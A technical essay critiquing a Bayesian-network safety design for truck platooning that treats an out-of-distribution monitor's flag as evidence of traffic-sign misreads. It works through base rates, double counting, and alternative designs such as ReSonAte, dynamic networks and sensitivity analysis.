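Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, which evaluates methods for predicting whether genetic variants cause disease, shows how it follows from a test's error rates. If d is the share of failures that the monitor flags and f is the share of good readings that it flags by mistake, then

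OR = (d / f) / [(1 − d) / (1 − f)]

A monitor doesn't have to be extraordinary to have an odds ratio of 28. Many combinations of detection and false-alarm rates give that ratio. For example, a monitor could detect 90% of failures while falsely flagging 24% of good readings, 80% while flagging 13%, or 50% while flagging 3.5%.

However, measured monitors can fall far short of this. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives an odds ratio of only 1.1 for the OOD monitor on ordinary images, and 2.7 for the monitor that examined the model's last layer. The OOD monitor's ratio would be higher if conditions sometimes changed drastically. It would be about 10 if half of the images were ordinary and half had severe noise, because the monitor flagged every noisy image and the model failed on most of them. Finding a runway is a different task from reading a sign, but the OOD monitor resembles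 the platoon's version of SafeML.

A monitor that examines the classifier itself can do much better. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes one built for the same German sign collection. The monitor stored which units near the classifier's output were active for each correctly classified training image. At runtime, it warned if the new pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of units. With that number set to zero, it flagged 33% of the images, and only 10% of those were misclassified. Raising the number to three cut the flagged share to 4.6%, of which 55% were misclassified.

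That is almost exactly the 54% that the platooning network gives S5 after a flag, so such a figure is achievable. But it is very uncertain, because the experiment covered only the stop sign and the percentages are consistent with a test of just 240 images, in which six of the 11 flagged images were misreads. The true share of misreads among flagged images could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The bigger problem for the platoon is that the same monitor produced 10% or 55% depending on one setting, so a designer has to measure the monitor at the setting it will use before choosing the network's probability.

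### Treating the flag as a fact

The flag can enter the network as hard evidence because the monitor's output is observed directly. A flag does not prove that the classifier has failed, so the conditional probability table (CPT) has to allow for flags on images that the classifier classified correctly.

Even when an out-of-distribution flag is correct, the classifier's label may still be right. Guérin and colleagues brightened ordinary photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness increased. A monitor that flagged every brightened image would be correct each time, because all of them differ from the training data. But the chance that a flagged image had the wrong label would range from 20% at the mildest level to 62% at the strongest.

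A yes-or-no flag gives the network the same input for every flagged image, whether the image is mildly or strongly altered. If the conditional probability table (CPT) assigns a 54% chance of failure to every flagged image, that may be about right for strongly altered images but will be far too high for mildly altered ones.

### Neglecting the base rate

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that even a low false-alarm rate can make many of an anomaly detector's alarms false when intrusions are rare. His example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms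 would be real. Catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them makes much less difference, reducing the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58% at the lower false-alarm rate.

All the anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his example. The problem is milder on the road because misread signs are much more common than the intrusions in his example, but the same calculation applies. The next table compares three monitors, each with an odds ratio of 28. The third column gives the base rate of S5 that each monitor would need to produce the published probabilities of 54% after a flag and 4% without one. The last column gives the probability of S5 after a flag if the base rate were 1%.

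| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate needed | Share of images flagged at that base rate | P(S5) after a flag if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 8% | 7% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 13% | 16% | 23% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 24% | 24% | 40% | 3.6% |

The 54% therefore results partly from the odds ratio of 28 and partly from an implicit assumption that S5 is quite common.

Changing the monitor can't remove that assumption. The overall probability of S5 is an average of the probabilities with and without a flag, so it can't be below the smaller one, which is 4.07% for a follower within the limit. Farhad and colleagues' sign classifier misread only 0.27% of its test images, about one-fifteenth of that minimum. Signs on a real road are harder to read than test images, but if 0.27% were the right base rate, a monitor that caught 90% of misreads would need a false-alarm rate of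 about 0.2% to justify a posterior of 54%.

An unrepresentative test can hide this problem. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose detections were right 95.5% of the time, on average, across two data sets in which at least 82% of the cases were genuine. In a third set, where only 10.5% were genuine, its detections were right 18.3% of the time. Bayes' rule with the new base rate predicted 17.7%. Six of the eight flags in the platooning scenarios were on real misreads, but that share would be much lower on a road where the classifier reads nearly every sign correctly.

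### Defining the state by the flag

The base-rate calculation assumes that S5 is true or false independently of the monitor, which the definitions in the 2025 paper make doubtful. In S5, the machine-learning perception is "deemed unreliable" because of an OOD or adversarial input, and SafeML is the component that determines this. S0 requires SafeML, among other conditions, to be satisfied, so a raised flag almost rules out S0 by definition.

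S5 could mean either of two things:

- If it means that the monitor has raised its flag, its probability should be 100% after a flag and 0% without one. The result would be certain but would add nothing to the flag.
- If it means that the classifier has failed, its probability should follow from the monitor's error rates and the base rate of failures.

The published 54% and 4% are too uncertain for the first meaning, and no error rates support them for the second.

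The definition of S5 also determines whether anyone can test the network. In scenario 6, the monitor raised its flag even though the classifier had read an 80 sign correctly. If S5 means that the classifier has failed, the network was wrong to make S5 the most probable state. If S5 means that the monitor has flagged the image as anomalous, the network was right, and no false alarm could count as an error.

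### Counting the same evidence twice

If designers add the classifier's confidence to the network as a second warning, it comes from the same image as the anomaly flag, and a dark image can cause both a flag and low confidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines double counting as combining pieces of evidence that partly rest on the same underlying evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses a Bayesian model in a different field, compares this to reading two newspapers that based their stories on the same wire report. The second newspaper adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would.

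A Bayesian network can handle dependent evidence if it represents the cause of the dependence. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity. Their readings are highly dependent because they are usually close, but their errors can still be independent once the true value is known. The hidden node for distance in Corradini and colleagues' network works for this reason. A flag and a confidence score need a similar node for whatever affected the image.

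Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 signs on a difficult road and gets 100 wrong. Of the misread images, 70% are dark, compared with 10% of the correctly read ones. The flag and the low-confidence warning each appear on 90% of dark images and 10% of bright ones, and apart from this they have nothing to do with each other or with the misreads. The numbers are illustrative:

| Evidence | Misread signs (of 100) | Correctly read signs (of 900) | P(misread) |
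|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 66 | 162 | 29% |
| Both warnings, counted correctly | 57 | 81 | 41% |
| Both warnings, treated as independent | 44 | 29 | 60% |

Treating the warnings as independent underestimates how often they appear together on a correctly read sign. The true number is 81, not 29, because most of these signs are dark and darkness triggers both warnings. *ANCHOR* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of overlap. If a hidden cause is present with probability β, and each signal matches the presence or absence of the cause with probability θₐ or θ_b, the covariance of the signals is

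β(1 − β)(2θₐ − 1)(2θ_b − 1)

For the correctly read signs, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0576. Across 900 signs, that accounts for the 52 extra cases.

The 60% figure must be too high. If the vehicle knew for certain that the image was dark, the probability of a misread would be 70 / (70 + 90), or 44%. Warnings that respond only to darkness cannot justify a higher probability, however many there are. In this example, double counting alone raises the inferred probability of a misread above 50%, which could be enough to change the vehicle's action.

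The second warning raises the probability from 29% to 41%, so ignoring it would also be wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) makes the general point that counting agreeing sources as a single report is also inaccurate unless they are complete copies of each other.

The published network has no node for the classifier's confidence, so this mistake can't occur there. But the flag still seems to reach the final state by more than one route. One node combines it with speed compliance and feeds "Is it safe?", while the final state also depends on the model's reliability. Several routes are fine if the conditional probability tables account for the overlap, but an expert who fills in each table separately can easily penalise the same flag in all of them.

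The posteriors may show signs of this. For a follower within the limit, the flag multiplies the odds of S4 relative to S0 by about 30. S4 covers multiple critical problems, such as a short gap and unreliable detection. The flag might count as unreliable detection, but it provides no evidence about the gap, which stayed safe in every scenario.

### False alarms and hidden hazards

A flag has the same effect on the network whatever caused it. If failures affected 1% of readings, and the monitor flagged 90% of those readings and 24% of good ones, about 96 of every 100 flags would be on good readings. Each flag would still make S5 the most probable state, and the follower would leave cooperative control.

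A dominant flag can also hide a hazard that the other sensors have detected correctly. When the flag is raised, evidence of speeding lowers the probability of S5 from 54% to 42%, but S5 remains the most probable state, so the action doesn't change. The next most probable states are S4 (23%) and S3 (18%), and the action for both is to slow down or brake.

The way the network divides the states makes this worse. Under the actions that Kabir and colleagues assigned in 2019, every state from S1 to S4 calls for slowing down or braking. For a flagged follower that is speeding, their combined probability is 54%. Slowing down is therefore more probable as the right response than switching to ACC, but S5 is still the most probable single state because the probability of slowing down is split among four states. Under the 2025 definitions, only S3 and S4 clearly call for deceleration, and their combined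 probability of 40% still almost equals S5's.

The reduction in S5 may even be in the wrong direction. A platoon follows a human driver who presumably keeps near the legal limit, so if the follower is travelling at 90 and the classifier reads a sign as 60, the speed is some reason to doubt the reading. In scenario 2, the sign was actually a 120. An accurate network might therefore assign a higher probability to classifier failure when the speed and the predicted limit disagree.

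### When the flag is silent

Without a flag, the probability of S5 falls from the 24% base rate to 4%. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 24% false-alarm rate would justify that reduction, but the OOD monitor in the runway experiment would not. With the same base rate, the probability of S5 would stay at about 24% without a flag from that monitor and rise only to 26% with one.

Better OOD detection wouldn't fully solve this. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, in 54 combinations of data sets and classifiers. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. All the missed errors were on familiar test images, which a perfect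 OOD detector never flags.

Adding the classifier's confidence doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier calculates its output scores from its internal features, so an unfamiliar object with the same features as a familiar one gets the same scores. If the monitor uses those features too, it can fail to flag the object while the classifier reports high confidence. A network that treated the absence of a flag and the high confidence as independent would count the same evidence of safety twice.

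Rare failures can also make a poor monitor look good. Axelsson found that when intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means that nothing is wrong, however few intrusions the detector catches. Similarly, if a classifier misreads 0.27% of signs, 99.73% of its readings are correct without any monitor, so finding that 99.7% of unflagged readings were correct would not be evidence that the monitor works.

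### Triggering the flag on purpose

If a flag alone is enough to cause a fallback, anyone who can make the monitor raise it can force the platoon apart. They don't need to make the classifier misread a sign, which may be harder, or interfere with the radar or the radio link. S5 can still be the most probable state even when the speed and distance readings are normal.

A fallback is often the right response to a tampered image, and the 2025 definition of S5 explicitly includes adversarial inputs. But making the vehicle harder to deceive can also make it easier to disrupt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists possible weaknesses of monitor architectures, including a failure to consider how security and safety interact. It also warns that a monitor can become out of date as sensors degrade or the environment changes. A worn camera lens could therefore have the same effect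 as an attacker, causing flags on every sign until someone replaced the lens.

Repeated false alarms can also lead people to miss real failures. Axelsson cites old security advice that burglars should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An automated vehicle doesn't become used to alarms as guards do, but its engineers may respond to complaints by making the monitor less sensitive, which would also make it miss more real failures.

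### The case for a dominant flag

The flag should dominate the network's estimate of classifier failure until the designers add other relevant evidence, such as a second source for the speed limit. Normal speed and distance readings provide little evidence about whether the classifier has read the sign correctly, so it is misleading to say that the flag overrides them.

A missed failure may also cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose that an unhandled misread costs K times as much as a needless fallback, and that the fallback fully prevents the harm. The vehicle should then fall back when

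P(misread) × K > 1 − P(misread)

With a probability of 3.6%, as in the last row of the base-rate table, this holds if K is more than about 27. A collision could easily be that many times worse than a temporary loss of fuel savings, but most misreads don't lead to collisions. If only one in three hid real speeding, as in the six misreads among the flagged scenarios, a dangerous misread would have to be about 80 times as bad as a needless fallback, which also seems possible.

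This is a strong argument for triggering a fallback on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify a posterior of 54%, since a fallback can be the right action at 3.6%. Raising the probability to make the vehicle cautious puts a judgement about consequences in the CPT, where nobody can check it. If another part of the system also takes consequences into account, the system will apply the same caution twice.

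The argument also assumes that the fallback prevents the harm. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) observes that a self-driving car on a highway can't pause its perception while the images are out of distribution. ACC partly avoids this problem because it can keep a safe gap without reading signs, but it leaves the wrong speed limit in place.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) sets a stricter standard than Arshadizadeh and colleagues, who defend false alarms as putting safety first. It holds that a good monitor makes a system safer without reducing its ability to do its job. False alarms come close to meeting that standard only if they are rare, which the network's probabilities make hard to believe. For a follower within the limit, a monitor consistent with the published posteriors must flag at least 7% of images to catch half of all failures,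 and 40% to catch 90%. If it flagged fewer than 1%, it would miss about nine failures in ten.

A real monitor may well catch most failures with fewer flags than this, but the published probabilities would then be wrong for it. The safety-first defence therefore conflicts with the table it is meant to support, because if the table's probabilities are right, a monitor that catches most failures will often disrupt the platoon.

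## Network designs that weigh the flag against other evidence

Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't explain the rates behind their 54% probability of S5. A designer can enter the detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate separately and let the network calculate the probability of a misread. Other evidence about the sign can then raise or lower that probability.

### Treating the flag as a symptom of a hidden shift

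In the three-variable example from the background section, Shift is a hidden node, which the vehicle never observes directly, and Flag is a symptom of it. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flag raised the probability of a misread to about 0.095.

Now add a stored map of speed limits. Suppose that the limit on the map agrees with 95% of correct readings and 5% of misreads. (It disagrees with some correct readings because maps go out of date.) The new node, Map agrees, has an arrow from Misread. If the map agrees with a flagged reading, then

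odds of a misread after the flag = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 0.105

odds after the map agrees = 0.105 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0055

This is a probability of about 0.006, which is lower than before the flag went up. The full set of results is:

| | No map | Map agrees | Map disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9.5% | 0.6% | 67% |
| No flag | 2.1% | 0.1% | 29% |

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive alone. The map also helps catch misreads that the monitor misses. Of the 256 misreads in 10,000 images, about 192 had no flag, and the map would conflict with roughly 182 of those. In the platooning scenario where the classifier read a 30 sign as 60, a map could also supply the correct limit, whereas switching to ACC does not.

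The calculation assumes that the map and the flag are unrelated once it is known whether the reading is correct. Roadworks can break this assumption, because a temporary sign may look unfamiliar and differ from the map. A roadworks node with arrows to Shift and Map agrees would represent this connection. If the map agreed with only 30% of correct readings at roadworks and the other rates stayed the same, disagreement after a flag would raise the probability of a misread there to about 13%, rather than 67%.

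This design needs measured detection and false-alarm rates for the flag, and a base rate of shift for each kind of road. If a misread can also help raise the flag, the network needs an extra arrow from Misread to Flag, and engineers have to measure four rates for the flag instead of two.

The design also lets the network keep Misread separate from the states that describe speed and distance. A suspected misread then does not lower the probability of "too close", whereas S5 does in the published network.

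### Using the monitor's score

To take account of how unusual an image is, a designer can divide the monitor's score into bands and give each band its own pair of rates. In the next table, the medium and high bands together contain the same 90% of shifted images and 5% of normal ones that raised the flag before. The split between them is illustrative:

| Score | Share of shifted images | Share of normal images | P(misread) |
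|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 95% | 2.1% |
| Medium | 40% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| High | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |

The old figure of 9.5% was a weighted average of 6.1% and 25%. With the bands, the vehicle can respond differently to a slightly unusual image and a very strange one.

Dividing the score into more bands requires more data. Only one normal image in 500 falls in the high band, so engineers would need thousands of normal images to estimate that rate reliably. A smooth curve from score to probability has fewer parameters to estimate, but it may have the wrong shape.

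### ReSonAte: from a monitor's score to a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses such a curve to estimate how often a vehicle would crash under current conditions. It builds on the bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how ordinary events can lead to accidents. Threats are on the left, consequences on the right, and between them is a single "top event", at which the system loses control of the hazard. Barriers along the paths can stop one event from leading to the next.

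Their simulated car had two threats, pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in its path. The top event was approaching one of these at an unsafe speed, and the consequence was a collision. A neural network that steered by camera was the barrier before the top event (B1 for pedestrians, B2 for vehicles). Automatic emergency braking, which relied on radar, was the barrier after it (B3). If R is the number of times an event happens per minute, then

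R(collision) = [R(pedestrian) × (1 − P(B1 works)) + R(vehicle) × (1 − P(B2 works))] × (1 − P(B3 works))

Suppose a vehicle blocks the lane once a minute, there are no pedestrians, the neural network succeeds 80% of the time and emergency braking works 90% of the time. The expected rate is 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 collisions a minute. If unfamiliar images cut the neural network's success rate to 40%, the collision rate triples to 0.06. An OOD score therefore affects the result only through the barrier that depends on the cameras, and radar evidence keeps its full weight.

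The OOD monitor was a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct 6,000 simulated images of clear and rainy scenes. It reconstructed unfamiliar images poorly, and a statistical test turned the reconstruction errors into a score. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converted the score to the probability that the barrier worked. This probability also depended on six yes-or-no signals from a blur detector and an occlusion detector on each of three cameras.

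**Estimating the probabilities.** Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios in which a vehicle in the road was the only threat. For each yes-or-no signal, they counted the n scenarios with a given value and the k of those in which the barrier failed, and then calculated

P(barrier works) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With one failure in eight scenarios, Laplace's rule gives a success probability of 0.8. The rule never gives exactly zero or one, so a small sample can't rule out either outcome. The sigmoid was fitted to the same data.

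**Combining them.** Measuring every combination of seven inputs would have taken far more simulations. Hartsell and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each input separately and combined the results by assuming independence. For k inputs, their strongest version of the assumption gives

P(works | s₁, …, s_k) = P(works | s₁) × … × P(works | s_k) / P(works)^(k−1)

This can produce probabilities above 1. If a barrier works 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time given either of two favourable signals, the formula gives 0.95² / 0.8 ≈ 1.13 for both signals together, so the assumption can't hold in that case. The formula can also exaggerate danger. Blur does little further harm when a camera is already covered, but the formula applies both penalties in full.

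### How well ReSonAte predicted collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates in 608 simulated runs, using 46 scenes with different weather and added faults such as excessive brightness, blur and covered cameras. Estimated and observed collisions were strongly correlated, but estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The independence assumption could be one reason, since several faults are most likely to occur together in those runs.

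They also compared the changing estimates with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the runs. This was a demanding comparison because no one could have known the average beforehand. The log likelihood, which measures how probable the observed results are under a model, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the changing estimates contain information. Averaged over the 608 runs, however, the probability ReSonAte gave to the outcome of a run was only about 5% higher than the probability the constant rate gave.

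The comparison doesn't show how much the OOD score contributed, because the weather and the fault detectors also affected the estimates. Testing a version without the score would have shown its contribution.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds. Almost all the added time came from the monitors that supplied its inputs, which lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about six metres in that extra time.

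The researchers also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one of its thrusters lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, and it fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), used the risk estimates to search for dangerous test scenes. After each simulation, the software used the resulting risk score to choose the next scene. In two versions of this search, 92% and 83% of the scenes were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for three standard methods that ignored earlier results. The risk score combined ReSonAte's own estimate with a count of offences such as running a red light. The percentages therefore don't independently confirm ReSonAte's accuracy, and a high-risk scene didn't necessarily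 include a crash.

### Combining frames over time

The networks so far judge one moment at a time. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same network for each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. Its simplest form is the hidden Markov model, which Charitos and van der Gaag (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, describe using three sets of probabilities:

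- how likely each hidden state is at the start
- how likely each state is to change into another at the next step
- how likely each observation is in each state

For the vehicle, the hidden state could be Shift and the observation could be Flag. Suppose conditions stay the same across two successive images and the monitor flags the first. That flag raises P(shift) from 0.02 to 0.27. If the monitor's errors on the two images are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds of a shift by another 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises P(shift) to 0.87 and the probability of a misread to 0.26. If the second image has no flag, P(shift) falls to 0.04.

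Successive frames look alike, however, so the errors won't be independent. A sticker that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause it in the next. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the second result copies the first in a certain share of cases and is independent in the rest:

| Share of cases in which the second result is a copy | P(shift) after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 |
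| 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.27 |

If the flags are perfectly correlated, the second adds no information. A network that assumed independence would reach 0.87 after two frames and near certainty after three. To prevent this, the designer can add an arrow from each flag to the next, or a node for a lasting harmless cause such as the sticker. Flags on different signs are more informative because a mark on one sign doesn't affect the other, while darkness affects both.

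An experiment with a different kind of monitor suggests that extra frames can add little. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a lidar-based detector had missed an object ahead of the car. They gave it information from inside the detector, for either one frame or four frames covering 1.5 seconds. The extra frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and, with the threshold set to catch 95% of failures, reduced the false-alarm rate from 82% to 76%.

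If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and each frame gave independent information, four frames would have raised the AUROC to about 0.83. By that measure, the four frames gave only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Correlation between frames is probably only part of the reason, since an object visible half a second ago may now be hidden, which makes older frames less relevant. In a related test, most of the gain in AUROC came from adding a second frame, and eight frames were hardly better than two.

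Information from several moments is more useful when the change itself matters, as it does when another car moves into the vehicle's lane. Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, used 15 time steps, a tenth of a second apart, to estimate from a car's sideways speed and position whether it was about to cut in. They added this estimate to an existing model of a careful human driver and compared the result with other safety models in a simulator:

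| Model | Crashes at low speed | Crashes at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Careful human driver | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The network performed much better than the driver model but slightly worse than two competing models at low speed. The test also doesn't isolate the benefit of combining time steps, because the network used evidence about sideways movement that the driver model lacked. The network did not include an OOD flag.

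Dynamic networks become large as designers add time steps, and they don't easily handle events on very different timescales. Kulkarni and Schumann (2025), in *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, propose keeping the network static and first processing its inputs with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. In their example, a drone's battery voltage counts as low only if it stays below 18 volts for two seconds, which filters out brief dips. If the voltage stays low for a minute, a separate rule reports that the battery is unusable.

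A platoon could use a similar rule that passes on a flag only if it lasts half a second. The rule is easier to check than a dynamic network, but at 110 km/h a vehicle would travel 15 metres before the network received any warning. Filtering would also change the flag's detection and false-alarm rates, so engineers would have to measure them again.

### Combining several monitors

A vehicle with two monitors could respond if either raises an alarm or only if both do. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on robot arms performing tasks such as stacking bowls. One monitor, the detector, checks the current image for signs of failure, and the other, the predictor, estimates whether the robot's next planned movements will lead to failure.

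They published the overlap between alarms for two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π₀, with 150 simulated runs each:

| Rule | OpenVLA: failures caught | OpenVLA: false alarms | π₀: failures caught | π₀: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| All alarms | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the "any alarm" rule. In each of four combinations of control model and benchmark, it gave earlier warnings and scored higher on their main measure, which rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. That measure gives failed and successful runs equal weight, which is reasonable when about half of all runs fail. If only 1% of runs failed, 3% of the OpenVLA alarms would be real under the "any alarm" rule and 6% under the "all alarms" rule.

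A Bayesian network doesn't have to use either rule. It can treat each pattern of alarms as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio equal to the pattern's frequency in failed runs divided by its frequency in successful ones. The ratios below follow from the published counts:

| Pattern | OpenVLA: failed / successful runs | Ratio | π₀: failed / successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | 41 / 6 | 6.8 | 38 / 1 | 57 |
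| Predictor only | 17 / 7 | 2.4 | 4 / 1 | 6 |
| Detector only | 4 / 8 | 0.5 | 9 / 1 | 13.5 |
| No alarm | 13 / 54 | 0.24 | 9 / 87 | 0.16 |

With OpenVLA, an alarm from the detector alone was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so it was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The "any alarm" rule would still respond to it. With π₀, the same pattern was strong evidence of failure. Some of these counts are tiny, so the ratios could easily be very different in another sample. But the counts suggest that designers should measure how monitors behave together on the system they will protect before choosing a rule.

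On these counts, a network that treats the monitors as independent would underestimate how often both miss the same failure. With OpenVLA, the detector missed 30 of the 75 failures and the predictor missed 17. If the misses were independent, both monitors would have missed about seven of the same failures, but they missed 13.

Measuring every pattern of monitor outputs soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no monitors can produce 1,024 patterns. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a Bayesian method, similar to ReSonAte's, that needs either samples from all the monitors together or strong independence assumptions.

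Another option mentioned in the paper is a copula, a function that combines separately measured distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen degree of dependence.

For a traffic-sign classifier, combining an input check with a monitor of its last layer is more promising than combining two monitors that both measure brightness.

### Hidden variables that absorb a shift

The designs so far have one Shift node for the image. But a shift can also affect other parts of the network, such as a distance sensor that has started to read too high. *Continuous Model Evaluation and Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Pavlin, de Villiers and colleagues, 2022) adds a hidden variable, called a "shock absorber", to each part of a network that might change.

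Suppose the follower's sensor measures a gap of 6.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, while other evidence indicates 5.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting each value by one over its variance gives 5.90 metres, close to the sensor's measurement. Adding a hidden variable for an unknown sensor offset, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre, raises the variance of the sensor reading from 0.01 to 1.01 and lowers the estimate to 5.08 metres.

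The new estimate is much better if the sensor has an offset of one metre, but if the sensor is working properly, the network has largely discarded its best measurement. Repeated comparisons reduce this problem. Pavlin and colleagues use the same offset variable for a series of events, so the estimate of the offset gradually improves. The network can then correct the readings and give them more weight again.

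They tested the idea on artificial data. The network had to identify which of three classes an object belonged to, using three sensors and two less reliable detectors. The first two columns below give its error rates. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of cases that would have to be shifted for the extended network to make fewer errors overall than the ordinary one:

| Network | Errors without a shift | Errors with shifted sensors | Share of shifted cases needed |
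|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 27.5% | – |
| Extended, 1 event | 8.5% | 14.6% | 38% |
| Extended, 4 events | 4.7% | 6.2% | 16% |
| Extended, 30 events | 1.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |

The extra variables are worthwhile for a single event only if shifts are very common, but with 30 events they have almost no downside. However, the offsets have to stay the same across all the events, which is plausible for a misaligned sensor but not for a patch of glare.

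The researchers generated the data from the extended model itself, so the shifts took the form the network assumes. Real shifts may not be simple offsets. The method also needs several sources of information about the same quantity. The platoon has two distance measurements but only one reading of each sign, so it would need a map or another vehicle's reading to detect a lasting change in its classifier.

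Unlike a single OOD flag, the hidden variables can show which part of the model has changed. If the posterior indicates a large offset in one sensor, engineers can update that sensor's table or remove the sensor from the network without changing the rest.

### Finding the table entries that matter most

All these designs add probabilities that someone has to estimate. Sensitivity analysis shows how much an error in one of them would change the result. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* gives the general form. That 2013 paper shows that if x is one entry in a CPT and the other entries in its distribution adjust in proportion, any posterior is

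f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The constants a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network, and software can find them by calculating the posterior for a few values of x. For the probability of a misread after a flag in the three-variable example, with x as the false-alarm rate, the function is

f(x) = (0.0196x + 0.0054) / (0.98x + 0.018)

At x = 0.05, this gives the familiar 0.095. At x = 0.10 it gives 0.063, and at x = 0.01 it gives 0.20.

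The steepness of the curve at the current value, ignoring its sign, is the sensitivity value. A value of 1.1 means that a small error in the entry produces an error 1.1 times as large in the posterior. Charitos and van der Gaag also calculate how far an entry can move before the decision changes. Suppose that the vehicle takes precautions when the probability of a misread is above 5%, a threshold chosen only for illustration:

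| Entry | Current value | Sensitivity value | Precautions continue if the entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of shift | 0.02 | 2.8 | above 0.007 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 1.1 | below 0.15 |
| Misread rate, normal images | 0.02 | 0.73 | at any value |
| Misread rate, shifted images | 0.30 | 0.27 | above 0.13 |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | above 0.29 |

The detection rate could fall from 90% to 30% without changing the decision. The base rate and the false-alarm rate matter much more, so engineers with limited time should measure those first.

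A small error in one probability can change a network's recommendation, as a medical example from Charitos and van der Gaag shows. Their network estimated a 13.4% chance that an intensive-care patient had pneumonia, just above the 12% threshold at which doctors should order more tests. It used 0.70 as the probability of a raised white-cell count in patients with pneumonia. If the true value were below 0.676, the recommendation would change.

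In a dynamic network, each entry appears at every time step, so the simple fraction becomes a ratio of polynomials. The curve can then cross a threshold more than once, so the same decision may hold over several separate ranges of the entry's value.

Changing one entry at a time can also miss the effect of errors in several entries at once. In the vehicle example, halving the base rate to 0.01 reduces the probability of a misread to 6.3%, and doubling the false-alarm rate to 0.10 has almost the same effect. The vehicle still takes precautions after either change alone, but both together reduce the probability to 4.3%, and the precautions stop. Global sensitivity analysis varies several entries together to find such effects. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) also names two tools for the one-at-a-time calculation, an R package called bnmonitor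 and an exact method called YODO.

### Detecting evidence that disagrees

A posterior can look normal even when the evidence behind it is contradictory. Suppose a gap is safe 95% of the time and each of two sensors classifies it correctly 99% of the time. If the follower's sensor indicates "safe" and the leader's indicates "unsafe", the readings cancel out, and the network gives a 95% chance that the gap is safe, as if neither sensor had returned a reading.

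Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that reveals such cases:

conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ]

The top of the fraction is how probable the findings would be together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how probable the network makes them. Findings from a normal case usually support one another, which makes the result negative. A positive result suggests a conflict. For the two sensors,

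P(follower "safe") = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

P(leader "unsafe") = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059

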